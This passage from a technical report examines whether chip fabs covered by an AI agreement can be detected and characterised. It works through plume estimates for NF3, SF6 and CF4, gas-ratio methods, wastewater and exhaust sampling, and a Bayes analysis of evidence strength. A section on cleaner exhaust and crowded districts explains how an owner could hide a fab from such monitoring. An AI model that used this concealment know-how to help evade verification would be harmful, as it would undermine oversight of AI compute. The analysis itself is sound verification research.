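A simple estimate shows why. Suppose a plant releases gas steadily and the gas mixes evenly through a plume of width w and depth h, which the wind carries away at speed u. The enhancement is then

enhancement = Q / (M n w h u),

where Q is the emission in grams per second, M the weight of a mole of the gas (71 grams for NF3) and n the number of moles of air in a cubic metre, about 42.

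Ten tonnes of NF3 a year is 0.32 grams a second. If the plume is 20 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep and the wind blows at 5 metres a second, 100 million cubic metres of air pass through it every second. The emissions raise the NF3 concentration in that air by about 1 ppt, and half a tonne a year raises it by about 0.05 ppt.

At a background of 4 ppt, a precision of 1.5 per cent means an error of 0.06 ppt in a single measurement. The 10-tonne plant would stand out clearly, but the half-tonne plant would not. In 2016, when there was much less NF3 in the air, the error was about 0.01 ppt. As NF3 builds up, small plumes become harder to detect unless the instruments improve.

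The next table gives the enhancements in ppt. The plume's assumed width is a fifth of its distance from the plant. Its assumed depth is 1 kilometre, except at 5 kilometres from the plant, where the gas has had time to mix through only 500 metres.

| Distance | 10 tonnes, wind 5 m/s | 0.5 tonnes, wind 2.5 m/s | 0.5 tonnes, wind 5 m/s | 0.5 tonnes, wind 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 42 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
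| 25 km | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 100 km | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 400 km | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

Analysts might reasonably ignore a single reading unless it exceeds the background by three times the error, here about 0.18 ppt. By that rule, in a wind of 5 metres a second, the half-tonne fab is detectable up to about 30 kilometres away. The 10-tonne plant is in theory detectable beyond 500 kilometres, but shifting winds would have broken up the plume by that distance.

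These are typical values, and real plumes vary a lot. For SF6 from Bad Wimpfen, the same formula gives 1.3 ppt at the Taunus Observatory if the plant releases 30 tonnes a year, but some peaks there exceed 10 ppt. Light winds, a shallow mixed layer or an uneven leak could each explain a peak several times higher than predicted. A fab that emits half a tonne a year from 100 kilometres away might therefore cause an occasional spike of 0.4 ppt, much like those in the NF3 record.

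If all of Germany's estimated 1.2 tonnes of NF3 came from Dresden, the formula gives 0.03 ppt at Taunus, half the error of one measurement. An enhancement of 0.4 ppt from Dresden under the same conditions would require emissions at a rate of about 15 tonnes a year, twelve times the official estimate for the whole country. A smaller source nearer the observatory, or a brief release while someone was changing a gas cylinder, seems more likely, but six samples are not enough to decide.

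Averaging samples helps mainly when the verifier already knows where the plant is. A plume whose width is a fifth of its distance from the plant covers about 3 per cent of the compass, so if all wind directions were equally common, it would pass over a given station on about 12 days a year. At 12 samples a day, the station would collect roughly 140 samples of the plume, and their average would have a random error of 0.005 ppt, a tenth of the half-tonne fab's signal at 100 kilometres.

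The error in the baseline would not shrink in the same way. At Taunus the background rises by 0.05 ppt about every eight weeks, which is as much as the fab would add, and it also varies with where the air comes from. If analysts knew where a fab was, they could compare air from its direction with air from either side at about the same time, and check whether the difference disappeared after a shutdown. To find an unknown fab, they would have to test every possible direction, and some would show an excess by chance.

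### Getting closer

A verifier who wants to detect smaller emissions can add stations, move the equipment closer to the plant or use a different kind of sensor. The limits in the table are rough calculations for a steady source of NF3 in a wind of 5 metres a second, and nobody has demonstrated them at a fab.

| Method | Distance | Smallest detectable source, tonnes a year | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
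| Fixed station with a Medusa | 100 km | 1.7 | Sometimes only a neighbouring country |
| Fixed station with a Medusa | 25 km | 0.4 | Usually a site in the country |
| Air samples from a vehicle | 5 km | 0.04 | Public roads |
| Air samples from an aircraft | 25 km | 0.4 | Overflight, or a plant near the coast |
| Open-path infrared | 1 km | 10 | Ground beside the plant |
| Infrared satellite, one reading | Orbit | 10,000 | None |

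A verifier would need some 200 stations, set about 42 kilometres apart in a square grid, to have one within 30 kilometres of every point in Germany. That is ten times the number of Medusas in the world in 2018. Even then, a station would detect a fab that releases half a tonne only when the wind blew from the fab towards the station. A network for finding plants that release 10 tonnes or more could be much sparser.

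Not every station needs its own Medusa. Meixner and colleagues explain that staff at Cabauw in the Netherlands filled flasks with air, which the University of Bristol analysed on a Medusa in its laboratory. A verifier could put simple flask samplers around a suspected site and send the flasks abroad for analysis. The host country would still have to allow the samplers and let the flasks leave.

**Vehicles.** A car can take samples close enough to detect even a well-abated fab, since emissions of half a tonne a year add about 2 ppt at 5 kilometres. Driving across the wind on different roads would also show which side of a town the gas comes from. But the Medusa takes about two hours to analyse each sample, so the driver would have to collect air in flasks for later. Filling one every 2 kilometres along a 300-kilometre route would produce 150 flasks, which would take a Medusa nearly two weeks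 to analyse. Vehicles are therefore better suited to checking a short list of buildings than to searching a province.

**Aircraft.** An aircraft can cross the plume at several heights and measure its width and depth, which a ground station has to take from a model. Multiplying the enhancement by the wind speed and the plume's cross-sectional area gives the emission rate. The crew would again need flasks for NF3. SF6 can be measured faster. Before 2023 the Frankfurt team measured it at Taunus with part of an instrument built for research flights, which took a reading every 20 minutes on the ground. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second travels 120 kilometres in that time, so the instrument would have to run much faster in flight to map a plume.

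An aircraft without permission to overfly a country can sample air in international airspace, which starts about 22 kilometres from the coast. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the North Pacific. Hsinchu in Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters and several fabs, is about 10 kilometres from the sea. An offshore wind could carry the combined plume of those fabs to an aircraft at a detectable concentration, but the crew could probably not distinguish one fab's emissions from those of its neighbours. This method would not work for a plant far inland, such as TSMC's in Arizona.

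**Open-path infrared** instruments send a beam across open ground and measure how much of it the gas absorbs. They give results within minutes and need no flasks. Their usual detection limit for gases of this kind is about one part per billion (1,000 ppt) over a few hundred metres. One kilometre from a fab, where the plume might be 200 metres wide and 100 metres deep, emissions of half a tonne of NF3 a year would add only about 50 ppt, and ten tonnes would add about 1,000 ppt. The method is therefore practical only beside the exhaust or for a plant with little abatement, and the verifier may have to place a mirror on the far side of the plume.

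No satellite can detect NF3 from a single fab. All the NF3 between the ground and space absorbs only about one ten-thousandth of the infrared radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. In the 20-kilometre plume, a plant emitting 10 tonnes a year would add 3 per cent to that, or about three parts in a million of the radiation. The noise in one channel of a typical infrared weather satellite is about a thousand times larger. By this estimate, a plant would have to emit about 10,000 tonnes a year to match the noise in one reading, roughly three times the world's emissions in 2021. Averaging 10,000 readings would lower the limit to about 100 tonnes a year, still ten times what the example fab would emit without abatement.

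The best satellites can detect individual methane leaks only when they reach around 100 kilograms an hour. A plant emitting ten tonnes of NF3 a year would release an average of 1.1 kilograms an hour.

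## Telling a leading-edge chip fab from other sources

After air measurements have traced a plume to one industrial district, a verifier still has to find out what kind of factory released it. NF3 could come from a chip fab, a display factory or a gas supplier, and a fab could be making AI processors, memory or chips for cars. Atmospheric scientists have separated chipmaking from aluminium smelting fairly well by comparing two gases. Their studies do not test whether gases can distinguish a leading-edge fab from an ordinary one, or even from a display factory.

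### Who else releases these gases

NF3 is the most promising single gas because few industries outside electronics use it. But Liu and colleagues list solar cells and flat panel displays among its uses, and they expect emissions to keep growing mainly because of demand for displays. A rise in a region's NF3 emissions therefore does not necessarily mean that the region is making more chips, and the regional totals do not show how much comes from each industry.

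A display factory builds transistors on large sheets of glass, using much the same cycle of deposition, patterning and etching as a fab, and has larger chambers to clean. In its profiles of display suppliers, EPA (2016) lists perfluorocarbons, CHF3, NF3 and SF6 as the emissions of most concern. Fabs release all of these too. Makers of both liquid-crystal and OLED screens use such gases.

There are fewer gas producers, but they can leak a lot. A plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of NF3 a year and loses 0.2 per cent of it releases 10 tonnes, twenty times as much as the example fab described earlier releases when all its abatement is working.

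SF6 is much less specific to electronics, because its largest source is the power industry's switchgear. *Repurposing of F-gases* puts worldwide emissions at about 9,000 tonnes in 2018, up from 7,300 in 2008, and links the recent growth to new power grids, particularly in Asia. About 12 per cent of the SF6 used in electrical equipment escapes during manufacture and installation. After installation, Britain's power industry lost an average of 1 per cent of its SF6 a year between 2010 and 2016.

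Switchgear that leaks only 1 per cent of its SF6 a year can still release as much as a fab. A plant that processes 50,000 large wafers a month would release about 2.1 tonnes of SF6 a year before abatement, based on the IPCC's average for gas use, or 0.2 tonnes if abatement removed 90 per cent. Switchgear containing 21 tonnes of SF6 would also leak about 0.2 tonnes a year, and a few large substations could hold that 21 tonnes. Magnesium foundries also release SF6, which they use to cover molten metal and stop it catching fire.

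Nobody has a reliable worldwide breakdown of SF6 emissions by industry. Guo and Fang (2024), in *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases*, compared the main inventories and found that they use different categories. EDGAR has no separate entry for electric power, while EPA's global inventory leaves out the chemical industry. EDGAR's total for 2021 is about twice EPA's. National figures can be more useful. Germany attributed 3.8 per cent of its 2022 SF6 emissions to semiconductors, but the same inventory missed the leak at Bad Wimpfen.

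Most CF4 emissions come from aluminium smelters. They dissolve aluminium oxide in a bath of molten fluoride salts and pass a current through it from carbon blocks. If the oxide runs low, the current starts to break down the salts instead, and their fluorine combines with the carbon to form CF4 and a little C2F6. Smelters also release smaller amounts in normal operation. Rare-earth producers use a similar process and emit the same two gases.

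Some chemical plants also release CF4, including those that make SF6. They contribute little to the world total, but they could cause confusion locally, because a plume containing both SF6 and CF4 might look like exhaust from a fab's etching machines.

### Using two gases to separate two industries

Wind dilutes every gas in a plume equally. If a smelter emits ten times as much CF4 as C2F6, the extra gas in the air will have the same ratio 5 or 500 kilometres away, since neither gas breaks down or washes out. A verifier can therefore measure the ratio without knowing the plume's depth or the wind speed.

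Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014) used this to divide global emissions between the aluminium and semiconductor industries in *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*. They needed places where only one of the two was present. For aluminium, they used plumes from two smelters in southern Australia, where nobody made chips. For semiconductors, they used air that had reached Gosan from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan between 2008 and 2010. Those countries had very little smelting and about 58 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity.

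The smelters released 0.10 ± 0.01 kilograms of C2F6 for each kilogram of CF4. Samples from the exhaust of a third Australian smelter gave 0.11, so this figure is well supported. The ratio for semiconductors was 0.40 ± 0.19. It is less certain because it is the average of 0.35 for South Korea, 0.34 for Taiwan and 0.51 for Japan.

With these two ratios, the totals for both gases are enough to work out each industry's share. If A is the CF4 from aluminium and S the CF4 from semiconductors, then

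total CF4 = A + S

total C2F6 = 0.10A + 0.40S,

and therefore

S = (total C2F6 − 0.10 × total CF4) / 0.30.

An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, cite global emissions for 2020 of 15 thousand tonnes of CF4 and 2.2 thousand tonnes of C2F6. With these figures, the formula gives 2.3 thousand tonnes of CF4 from semiconductors, or 16 per cent. The table shows how much this estimate changes across Kim and colleagues' range for the semiconductor ratio.

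| Semiconductor ratio (C2F6 / CF4) | CF4 from semiconductors, thousand tonnes | Share of global CF4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 6.4 | 42% |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 0.59 | 1.4 | 10% |

Aluminium is the larger source in every row, but the semiconductor share varies more than fourfold. The global totals are also uncertain, and they were the main source of error in the 2014 study.

Kim and colleagues also compared their results with the emissions that industry and governments had reported. Averaged over 1990 to 2010, the semiconductor industry's reported CF4 emissions were too low by a factor of about 3.6 (range 1.4 to 25). Kim and colleagues suspected that real fabs abate less than the 90 per cent usually assumed, but they could not check this thoroughly because companies generally treat the details as trade secrets.

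The semiconductor ratio is also out of date, because many fabs have since switched from C2F6 to NF3 for cleaning their chambers. The example fab's NF3 cleaning uses no C2F6 but forms 19 tonnes of CF4 a year as a by-product, before abatement. If the fab's etching machines released only a little C2F6, its ratio could fall to 0.1 or below, and the formula would count it as a smelter. This mistake is most likely for a modern plant, the kind an AI agreement would be concerned with. A verifier could guard against it by also measuring NF3, which smelters do not use.

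### Where China's CF4 comes from

Kim, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia*, applied an inversion to the Gosan data for 2008 to 2019. They attributed most of China's emissions to the aluminium industry, and most of Japan's and South Korea's to the semiconductor industry. China's aluminium industry was the main cause of the global increase since 2015, although Japanese and South Korean chipmakers contributed significantly. The emissions estimated from air measurements were well above reported emissions for both Japan and South Korea, and the team again suspected that abatement works less well than companies assume.

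Gosan receives little air from western China, where many of the smelters are. An and colleagues filled that gap with nine stations in China, two of them in the northwest. They estimated that China's CF4 emissions rose from 4.7 thousand tonnes in 2012 to 8.3 thousand in 2021. In 2020, China accounted for about two-thirds of global CF4 emissions.

The northwest was the largest source in most years and accounted for about half of the national increase. It has few people but produces more aluminium than any other part of China. An and colleagues used a prior that distributed emissions by the brightness of lights at night, which would favour the crowded east. The inversion still moved much of the CF4 to the northwest, so the measurements must have strongly supported that shift. Leaving out the two northwestern stations changed the national total by only about 12 per cent on average, but lost some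 detail about where in the west the gas came from.

The ratios fit this picture. In the northwest and southwest they were close to 0.1, as expected for smelters. In the east, which has smelters, fabs and display factories, the average was 0.28. Using Kim and colleagues' 2014 ratios, about 60 per cent of the east's CF4 would have come from semiconductors and displays. If the true ratio for those industries were 0.5, their share would be 45 per cent. An and colleagues say only that the two groups' contributions were comparable, which seems reasonable.

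Ratios can therefore show that a region has a substantial electronics industry, but they don't identify individual plants. An and colleagues compared their maps with a list of fabs from Wikipedia to see whether emissions coincided with chipmaking. An undeclared fab would not be on the list, and its gas would add to the total for its region.

A single plant's ratio is also hard to measure from far away. Suppose the fab in the earlier example, which releases 2.1 tonnes of CF4 a year, also releases 0.84 tonnes of C2F6, a ratio of 0.4. In a typical wind, its plume 100 kilometres away would contain about 0.18 ppt of extra CF4 and 0.05 ppt of extra C2F6. The instrument's error in one measurement is about 0.12 ppt for CF4 and 0.05 ppt for C2F6, so a ratio calculated from one sample would be almost meaningless. At 5 kilometres, the extra amounts would be about 40 times larger, and one sample could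 give the ratio to within a few per cent.

### Logic, memory, older chips and displays

Kim and colleagues' 2014 figures allow a rough comparison of memory and logic production, though the study was not designed to make one. South Korea's chip industry mostly makes memory and Taiwan's mostly makes logic chips, yet their ratios of C2F6 to CF4 were nearly the same, at 0.35 and 0.34. Japan's ratio was clearly higher, but the data don't show whether this was because of its products, its older plants or its abatement. The comparison is weak because South Korea and Taiwan also had large display industries and the measurements are more than fifteen years old. Still, it gives no reason to expect this ratio to distinguish logic fabs from memory fabs.

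Display factories are no easier to tell from chip fabs, since An and colleagues give a single ratio, generally above 0.4, for displays and semiconductors together. That threshold is too strict even as a test for electronics in general, because the South Korean and Taiwanese ratios are below it.

Older fabs may be easier to recognise. A plant that still cleans its chambers with C2F6 should have a higher ratio of C2F6 to NF3 in its emissions than one that uses remote cleaning with NF3. This ratio could help a verifier rule out some old plants, but it would not identify a leading-edge fab, because display factories and plants that make mid-range chips on 300-millimetre wafers also clean with NF3.

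c-C4F8 and the heavier perfluorocarbons in some cooling liquids are rarer gases, but they may still be hard to trace to a chip fab. Droste, Adcock and colleagues (2020), in *Trends and emissions of six perfluorocarbons*, measured c-C4F8 and five heavier compounds in air from Australia, Britain and Taiwan. The samples from Taiwan had the highest and most variable concentrations. Taiwan's chip industry may be one source, but the team collected the samples in March and April, when the wind usually blows from the north, so some of the gas may have come from elsewhere in East Asia.

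Perfluorocarbons of this kind have many other uses. Droste and colleagues list refrigerants, fire protection, solvents and the manufacture of fluoropolymers, which include the plastics in non-stick coatings. They describe the sources of all six compounds as poorly constrained. A strong c-C4F8 signal could therefore come from a fluoropolymer plant, and even if it came from a fab, it would not show what kind of chip the fab was making.

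A better instrument would not help with some distinctions, such as whether a fab is making AI processors or phone processors. TSMC can make both with the same manufacturing process. The main difference between them is the pattern that the lithography machine projects onto the wafer. The machines, the gases and the order of the steps can be almost identical, so the exhaust should be too. Exhaust from different processes may differ more, but abatement and the choice of recipe could easily hide the difference.

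The American plants' reports to EPA could show whether plants that make logic chips have consistently different ratios from plants that make memory. But if the standard factors behind those reports are wrong for a particular process, the ratios will be wrong too. Air samples taken beside the same plants would be better evidence.

A uranium particle is direct evidence of enrichment, which is what a nuclear agreement restricts. A fab's exhaust gives no such evidence of what its chips can do, which is what an AI agreement would restrict. The ratio of fluorinated gases in the exhaust depends on which gases the engineers chose and how much of each the machines and scrubbers destroyed.

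### How much a detection should count

A signal can appear at nearly every fab and still be weak evidence that a particular plant is one. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal at a fab / chance of the signal at another plant).

Suppose that 95 per cent of fabs and 60 per cent of the other plants on a verifier's list produce a detectable signal. These figures are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones. Detecting the signal at a plant would then multiply the odds that it is a fab by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

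If one of the 20 plants on the list is a fab, each plant has a 5 per cent chance of being the fab before testing (odds of 1 to 19). A positive result raises that chance to just under 8 per cent (1 to 12), because about 11 of the 19 other plants would also test positive.

A negative result is more informative in this example. Only 5 per cent of fabs would produce no signal, compared with 40 per cent of the other plants, so a negative result cuts the odds that a plant is a fab to an eighth. The verifier could expect to cross seven or eight of the other plants off the list, with a 5 per cent chance of crossing off the fab by mistake. This might save some inspections, but only if it is correct that 95 per cent of fabs produce a signal.

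The strength of a positive result depends mostly on how rarely innocent plants produce the signal. If a trace appeared at only a third of secret plants but at one innocent plant in a thousand, finding it would multiply the odds that a plant is secret by more than 300. Highly enriched uranium is closer to this kind of evidence, although the particles on Iran's imported centrifuge parts show that it can have an innocent explanation.

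Measuring more gases helps less than adding independent signals would, because a display factory that releases NF3 probably releases SF6 as well. Three independent signals, each multiplying the odds by 1.6, would together multiply them by about 4. But suppose that, among plants where the verifier has already detected NF3, SF6 is detectable at 95 per cent of the fabs and 90 per cent of the others. Finding SF6 would then multiply the odds by only a further 1.06.

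### Cleaner exhaust, different gases and crowded districts

An owner who wants to hide a fab can reduce its emissions with better abatement. If the example fab's scrubbers destroyed 99 per cent of the NF3 instead of 95, the fab would release 0.1 tonnes a year instead of 0.5. The distance at which a station could detect it in one sample would shrink from about 30 kilometres to roughly 10.

CF4 could also become easier to destroy. *Optimization of Sol–Gel Catalysts with Zirconium and Tungsten Additives* describes catalysts that break it down with water at lower temperatures than burning requires. Companies have good environmental reasons to install these catalysts, so a verifier could not treat unusually clean exhaust as a sign of concealment.

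Good abatement at leading-edge fabs can turn a positive result into evidence that a plant is not one. If only 30 per cent of leading-edge fabs were detectable, compared with 60 per cent of other plants, a positive result would halve the odds that a plant was a leading-edge fab, and a negative result would multiply them by 1.75. A verifier who kept using the old figures would draw the wrong conclusion from either result.

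If the industry replaced NF3 with other gases, a network designed to detect NF3 would lose part of its signal, even if nobody was trying to evade it. Researchers are looking for a replacement because of NF3's effect on the climate. *Silicon Oxide Etching Process of NF3 and F3NO Plasmas* reports that one candidate, F3NO, removed silicon oxide films well enough in tests to be promising for chamber cleaning. Some fabs already use pure fluorine.

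A new fab is also harder to detect from its gas in a district where NF3 emissions are already high. Suppose a district releases 20 tonnes of NF3 a year and scientists can estimate its emissions to within 20 per cent. The margin of error is then 4 tonnes, as much as eight of the well-abated example fabs would release, so a new fab there would be very hard to detect. The owner would have ordinary commercial reasons to build there, close to suppliers and skilled workers.

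Abatement sometimes fails, and the measurements from East Asia suggest that it works less well in practice than companies assume. But a large fab may have thousands of scrubbers, and most failures affect only one or a few machines, so failures would raise the fab's steady emissions rather than cause the occasional large spike that a distant station might detect. If a plant had 1,000 scrubbers and each was out of action 5 per cent of the time, about 50 would be off at any moment, and usually between 43 and 57. A power cut could stop all the scrubbers at once, but it would also stop production.

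Another reply is that tracking several gases makes complete concealment harder than tracking one. A fab that replaced NF3 for cleaning would still need gases for etching, and engineers cannot easily give up the carbon-containing ones that protect the walls of a deep hole. They would also have to retest their recipes after any change, which could be expensive at a leading-edge fab. But tracking several gases helps less in telling the fab apart from a display factory, for the reasons that limit the Bayes calculation.

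The most persuasive reply is that a new source would stand out in a region with no electronics industry. A persistent NF3 plume there would have few innocent explanations, perhaps only a new display factory, solar-cell factory or gas plant, and satellite images could help to check for those. The chance of detecting such a signal if there were no fab would therefore be much lower than 60 per cent.

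However, a monitoring station has to be nearby, and the regions with the least industry often have the least monitoring. Guo and Fang cite earlier work showing that the main networks do not cover southern, western and central Asia, most of Africa or any of South America. They also found that global inventories of NF3 differ by as much as 90 per cent, and that developing countries' reports to the United Nations contain no figures for it. A blank entry in an inventory may mean that a country has no emissions or that nobody has calculated them.

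North Korea shows how much uncertainty can remain even with a station in the next country. The inventories list no NF3 emissions for North Korea. Guo and Fang report estimates from air measurements for 2014 and 2015 that range from minus 55 to 255 tonnes a year. The measurements are therefore consistent with no emissions, but also with 25 fabs that each release 10 tonnes a year with no abatement.

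## Sampling inside and beside a declared chip fab

Inspectors with access to a declared fab do not have to work out where a plume came from. They can sample the wastewater, the exhaust, indoor surfaces and the air at the fence, and they can ask for the plant's gas records. This evidence can show fairly reliably whether the fab is running, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many wafers the fab processes. Inspectors who are already inside can usually count the wafers instead.

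### What leaves in the wastewater

Fabs rinse every wafer many times. *Challenges and opportunities in PFAS waste management* reports that a single plant can produce up to 35,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day, containing hundreds of chemicals.

Fluoride gets into this water mainly from the hydrofluoric acid (HF dissolved in water) that fabs use to clean wafers and strip silicon oxide, and from the scrubbers that wash HF out of the exhaust. The treatment plant then usually adds calcium, which turns most of the fluoride into solid calcium fluoride that settles as sludge. *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater* (Droz, Heron and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.66 to 100 milligrams of fluoride per litre after treatment. Differences in treatment could easily explain much of that 150-fold range, so the fluoride in a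 fab's discharge is a poor measure of its production.

The sludge should be a better one. The example fab from earlier sections uses 500 tonnes of NF3 a year, which contains about 400 tonnes of fluorine. If all of that reached the sludge, it would make about 820 tonnes of dry calcium fluoride. A flow of 20,000 cubic metres of water a day with 10 milligrams of fluoride per litre would carry away only 73 tonnes of fluoride a year. Inspectors would still have to subtract the fluoride that came from hydrofluoric acid, so they would also need records of the plant's acid purchases.

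Tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) is the usual developer for resist. Fabs use some in most patterning steps, so consumption should rise with the number of wafers and the number of layers. But display factories also use TMAH, and bacteria in a treatment plant can break it down. Some metal-containing resists for EUV machines need an organic solvent instead, so a fab that adopted them could use less TMAH for the same number of layers.

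Copper enters the water when fabs plate and polish the wiring. It is a poor indicator of how advanced a plant is, because chipmakers have used copper wiring since the late 1990s. Cobalt and ruthenium are better indicators because some advanced processes use them in very thin films around the finest wires. The quantities are tiny, though. A cobalt film 2 nanometres thick weighs about 1.3 milligrams on a 300-millimetre wafer. If a fab put ten such films on each of 50,000 wafers a month, polished all of it off into the drains and discharged 20,000 cubic metres of water a day, the water would contain about 1 microgram of cobalt per litre. A laboratory can measure that, but ordinary water may contain a similar amount. Ruthenium is much scarcer in nature and should be easier to distinguish from the background, although makers of hard disks also use it.

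The fluoride range comes from published measurements. The case for using sludge, TMAH and metals is inferred from how fabs work, and a verifier would have to test it at real plants before relying on it.

### PFAS from the patterning chemicals

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a large family of durable compounds with carbon-fluorine bonds. Many resists contain PFAS in their photoacid generators, which release acid where light strikes. The acid changes how easily the developer dissolves the resist.

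Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021), in *Target and Nontarget Analysis of Per- and Polyfluoralkyl Substances in Wastewater*, sampled three American fabs at three points each: the drain from patterning, a pipe further along and the final discharge. They first looked for 25 known PFAS. One of these, PFBS, was present at all nine points and was most concentrated in the patterning drains, at 505 to 8,040 nanograms per litre. Jacob and colleagues expect it came from photoacid generators. In the final discharge, the 25 compounds totalled 623, 394 and 376 nanograms per litre at the three fabs.

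They then searched for PFAS not on the list and found 133. Including these raised the estimated totals to 1,490, 78,700 and 2,170 nanograms per litre. The new totals are rough, because laboratories had no pure samples of most of the compounds to calibrate against. Still, the 25 listed compounds made up only about 0.5 per cent of the estimated total in the second fab's discharge.

A larger set of figures comes from SIA's *2023 Survey Results*, which the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, a group within the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), published in January 2025. It covers 26 fabs that seven companies operate in the United States, Europe and Asia. Wastewater Digest's *PFAS in semiconductor manufacturing* gives the main results:

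| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed PFAS in the wastewater, nanograms per litre | Not detectable | 840 | 2,824 |
| Listed PFAS released, grams a day | 0.002 | About 4 | 13 |
| Wastewater, cubic metres a day | About 200 | – | 28,000 |

The companies submitted their survey data voluntarily, EMSNow notes, and used standard tests for listed compounds. Those tests would have missed nearly all the PFAS in a plant like the second fab in Jacob and colleagues' study.

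The survey also shows why PFAS would be a poor guide to output. PFAS releases varied by a factor of 6,500 between fabs, while wastewater volume varied by a factor of 140. The consortium attributes the variation to differences in products, chemicals, equipment and treatment as well as size. A fab's PFAS may also depend on where it buys its chemicals. Droz and colleagues note that researchers in Taiwan found very different kinds of PFAS from those in the American plants, and suggest that the two chemical markets may differ.

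Inspectors would need to sample the fab's own outlet, because a municipal treatment plant mixes the fab's PFAS with PFAS from households and other industries. Wastewater Digest cites an average of 98 nanograms of PFAS per litre in treated water from 38 American municipal plants, or about 11 grams a day at the plants' median capacity. The 4 grams a day from an average fab would be hard to distinguish from the PFAS from other sources.

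### Air around Hsinchu Science Park

The best evidence that pollutant levels in the air beside fabs track production comes from Hsinchu in Taiwan. For *Concentration Profiles of Acidic and Basic Air Pollutants Around an Industrial Park*, Tsai, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled air at 13 sites around the science park for 12 hours each month from August 2000 to October 2001, collecting 195 samples. They measured acids, ammonia and fine particles, and compared the results with the monthly sales of the park's companies, which they used as a proxy for production.

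Only fluoride followed sales closely. Almost all of the fluoride was HF gas, and its level fell between February and June 2001, when production declined. The park used more sulphuric acid than any other acid, but sulphate showed no such pattern because sulphuric acid hardly evaporates and most of the sulphate probably came from elsewhere in the region.

HF is also far easier to measure than NF3. At some sites the fluoride exceeded Taiwan's limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 12,000 ppt of HF. The example fab's NF3 would add about 2 ppt 5 kilometres away. HF dissolves in rain and sticks to surfaces, so it is useful only near the plant. Modern scrubbers may also leave less of it than those of 2001 did.

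The Hsinchu result is less helpful for checking a single fab. The park had 312 companies, of which 123 worked on integrated circuits, and the sales figures covered them all. Sales can also come weeks after production. Wind had a large effect too. Depending on the site, HF levels in August 2001, when the air was nearly calm, were 0.77 to 2.36 times those in windy September. Tsai and colleagues argue from the link with sales that one day's sampling can represent a whole month, but fifteen sampling days are weak evidence for that.

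### Wiping surfaces indoors

Scher and Thiergart do not include swipes among their methods for inspecting fabs, so we can only infer whether swipes would reveal anything useful there.

Tin is the most obvious residue to look for. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and some newer EUV resists also contain tin. Traces of tin in the drain of a resist-coating machine, or on the walls of a chamber that etches EUV layers, would suggest the plant had used such resists. Tin from the light source is less likely to reach the room because the source operates inside a vacuum vessel.

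Detecting tin would be weak evidence on its own, since solder contains tin and is present wherever people assemble or repair electronics. EUV machines do not change the tin's isotopes, so a laboratory could not distinguish their tin from solder by measuring isotopes, as it does for uranium. The chemical form or the accompanying metals might help, but the laboratory would need reference samples from known fabs.

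Clean rooms are also bad places to look for dust. Their air passes through filters continually, and staff clean surfaces and test for stray metals because contamination ruins chips. Residue is more likely to build up inside pumps, drains and exhaust ducts, where sampling may require stopping and opening a machine.

Inspectors who can take swipes in a room can also see whether it contains an EUV machine, which is about the size of a bus. Swipes would be more useful if the owner had removed a machine and denied ever having it. Even then, the residue might have arrived on second-hand equipment, much as uranium reached Iran on centrifuge parts.

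### Measuring the exhaust

Inspectors could measure the fluorinated gases in a fab's exhaust with a mass spectrometer or an infrared spectrometer. CF4 and NF3 absorb infrared light at different wavelengths, and stronger absorption means more gas.

Both instruments give a concentration, so the verifier also needs to know how much exhaust is flowing. *Improving the Measurement of Characteristic Parameters for the Determination of GHG Emissions* describes the Korean method, which adds a known flow of krypton and measures how much the exhaust dilutes it:

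exhaust flow = krypton flow / krypton's share of the exhaust.

If 0.1 litres of krypton a minute make up 0.1 per cent of the exhaust, the total flow is 100 litres a minute. Multiplying this flow by the NF3 concentration gives the rate at which NF3 passes the instrument.

South Korea's environment ministry plans to introduce real-time monitoring of fab emissions. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of a Real-Time Monitoring System for the Flow Rate and Concentration*, tested whether a small mass spectrometer, of a kind chipmakers already use to monitor their processes, could replace an infrared spectrometer. They passed varying amounts of CF4 and NF3 through an etching chamber and compared the two instruments' readings. With the plasma on, most of the mass spectrometer's estimates were within 10 per cent of the infrared readings. With the plasma off, its NF3 estimates were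 about as accurate, but its CF4 estimates were worse, partly because the mass spectrometer itself breaks up CF4. *Real-Time Monitoring and Quantification of Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Semiconductor/Display Manufacturing* (Jeong, 2026) summarises the same experiment.

This test used one chamber, and the gas was far more concentrated than it would be in a fab's exhaust stack. The lowest NF3 concentration in the infrared calibration was 2,000 parts per million. If the example fab released half a tonne of NF3 a year in 500,000 cubic metres of exhaust an hour, the stack would contain about 0.04 parts per million, one fifty-thousandth of that calibration level. A verifier therefore has to choose between measuring strong signals at hundreds or thousands of machines and measuring a very weak one at a few stacks.

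Measuring the gas entering and leaving a scrubber shows how much of it the scrubber destroys. *Perfluorocarbon destruction and removal efficiency* reports such measurements on a plasma scrubber at a working fab, so the technique is practical for spot checks.

Direct measurements can also correct the standard factors that companies use to calculate their emissions. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of F-GHGs Emission Estimates*, measured Korean plants with advanced abatement and concluded that the IPCC's 2006 factors overestimate those plants' emissions. Air measurements over South Korea, however, had suggested that reported emissions were too low. Both findings could be right if the plants in the study had better equipment than most, or if much of the unreported gas came from display factories and gas suppliers. A verifier should not apply factors from the best-equipped plants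 to the whole industry.

### Checking the declared number of wafers

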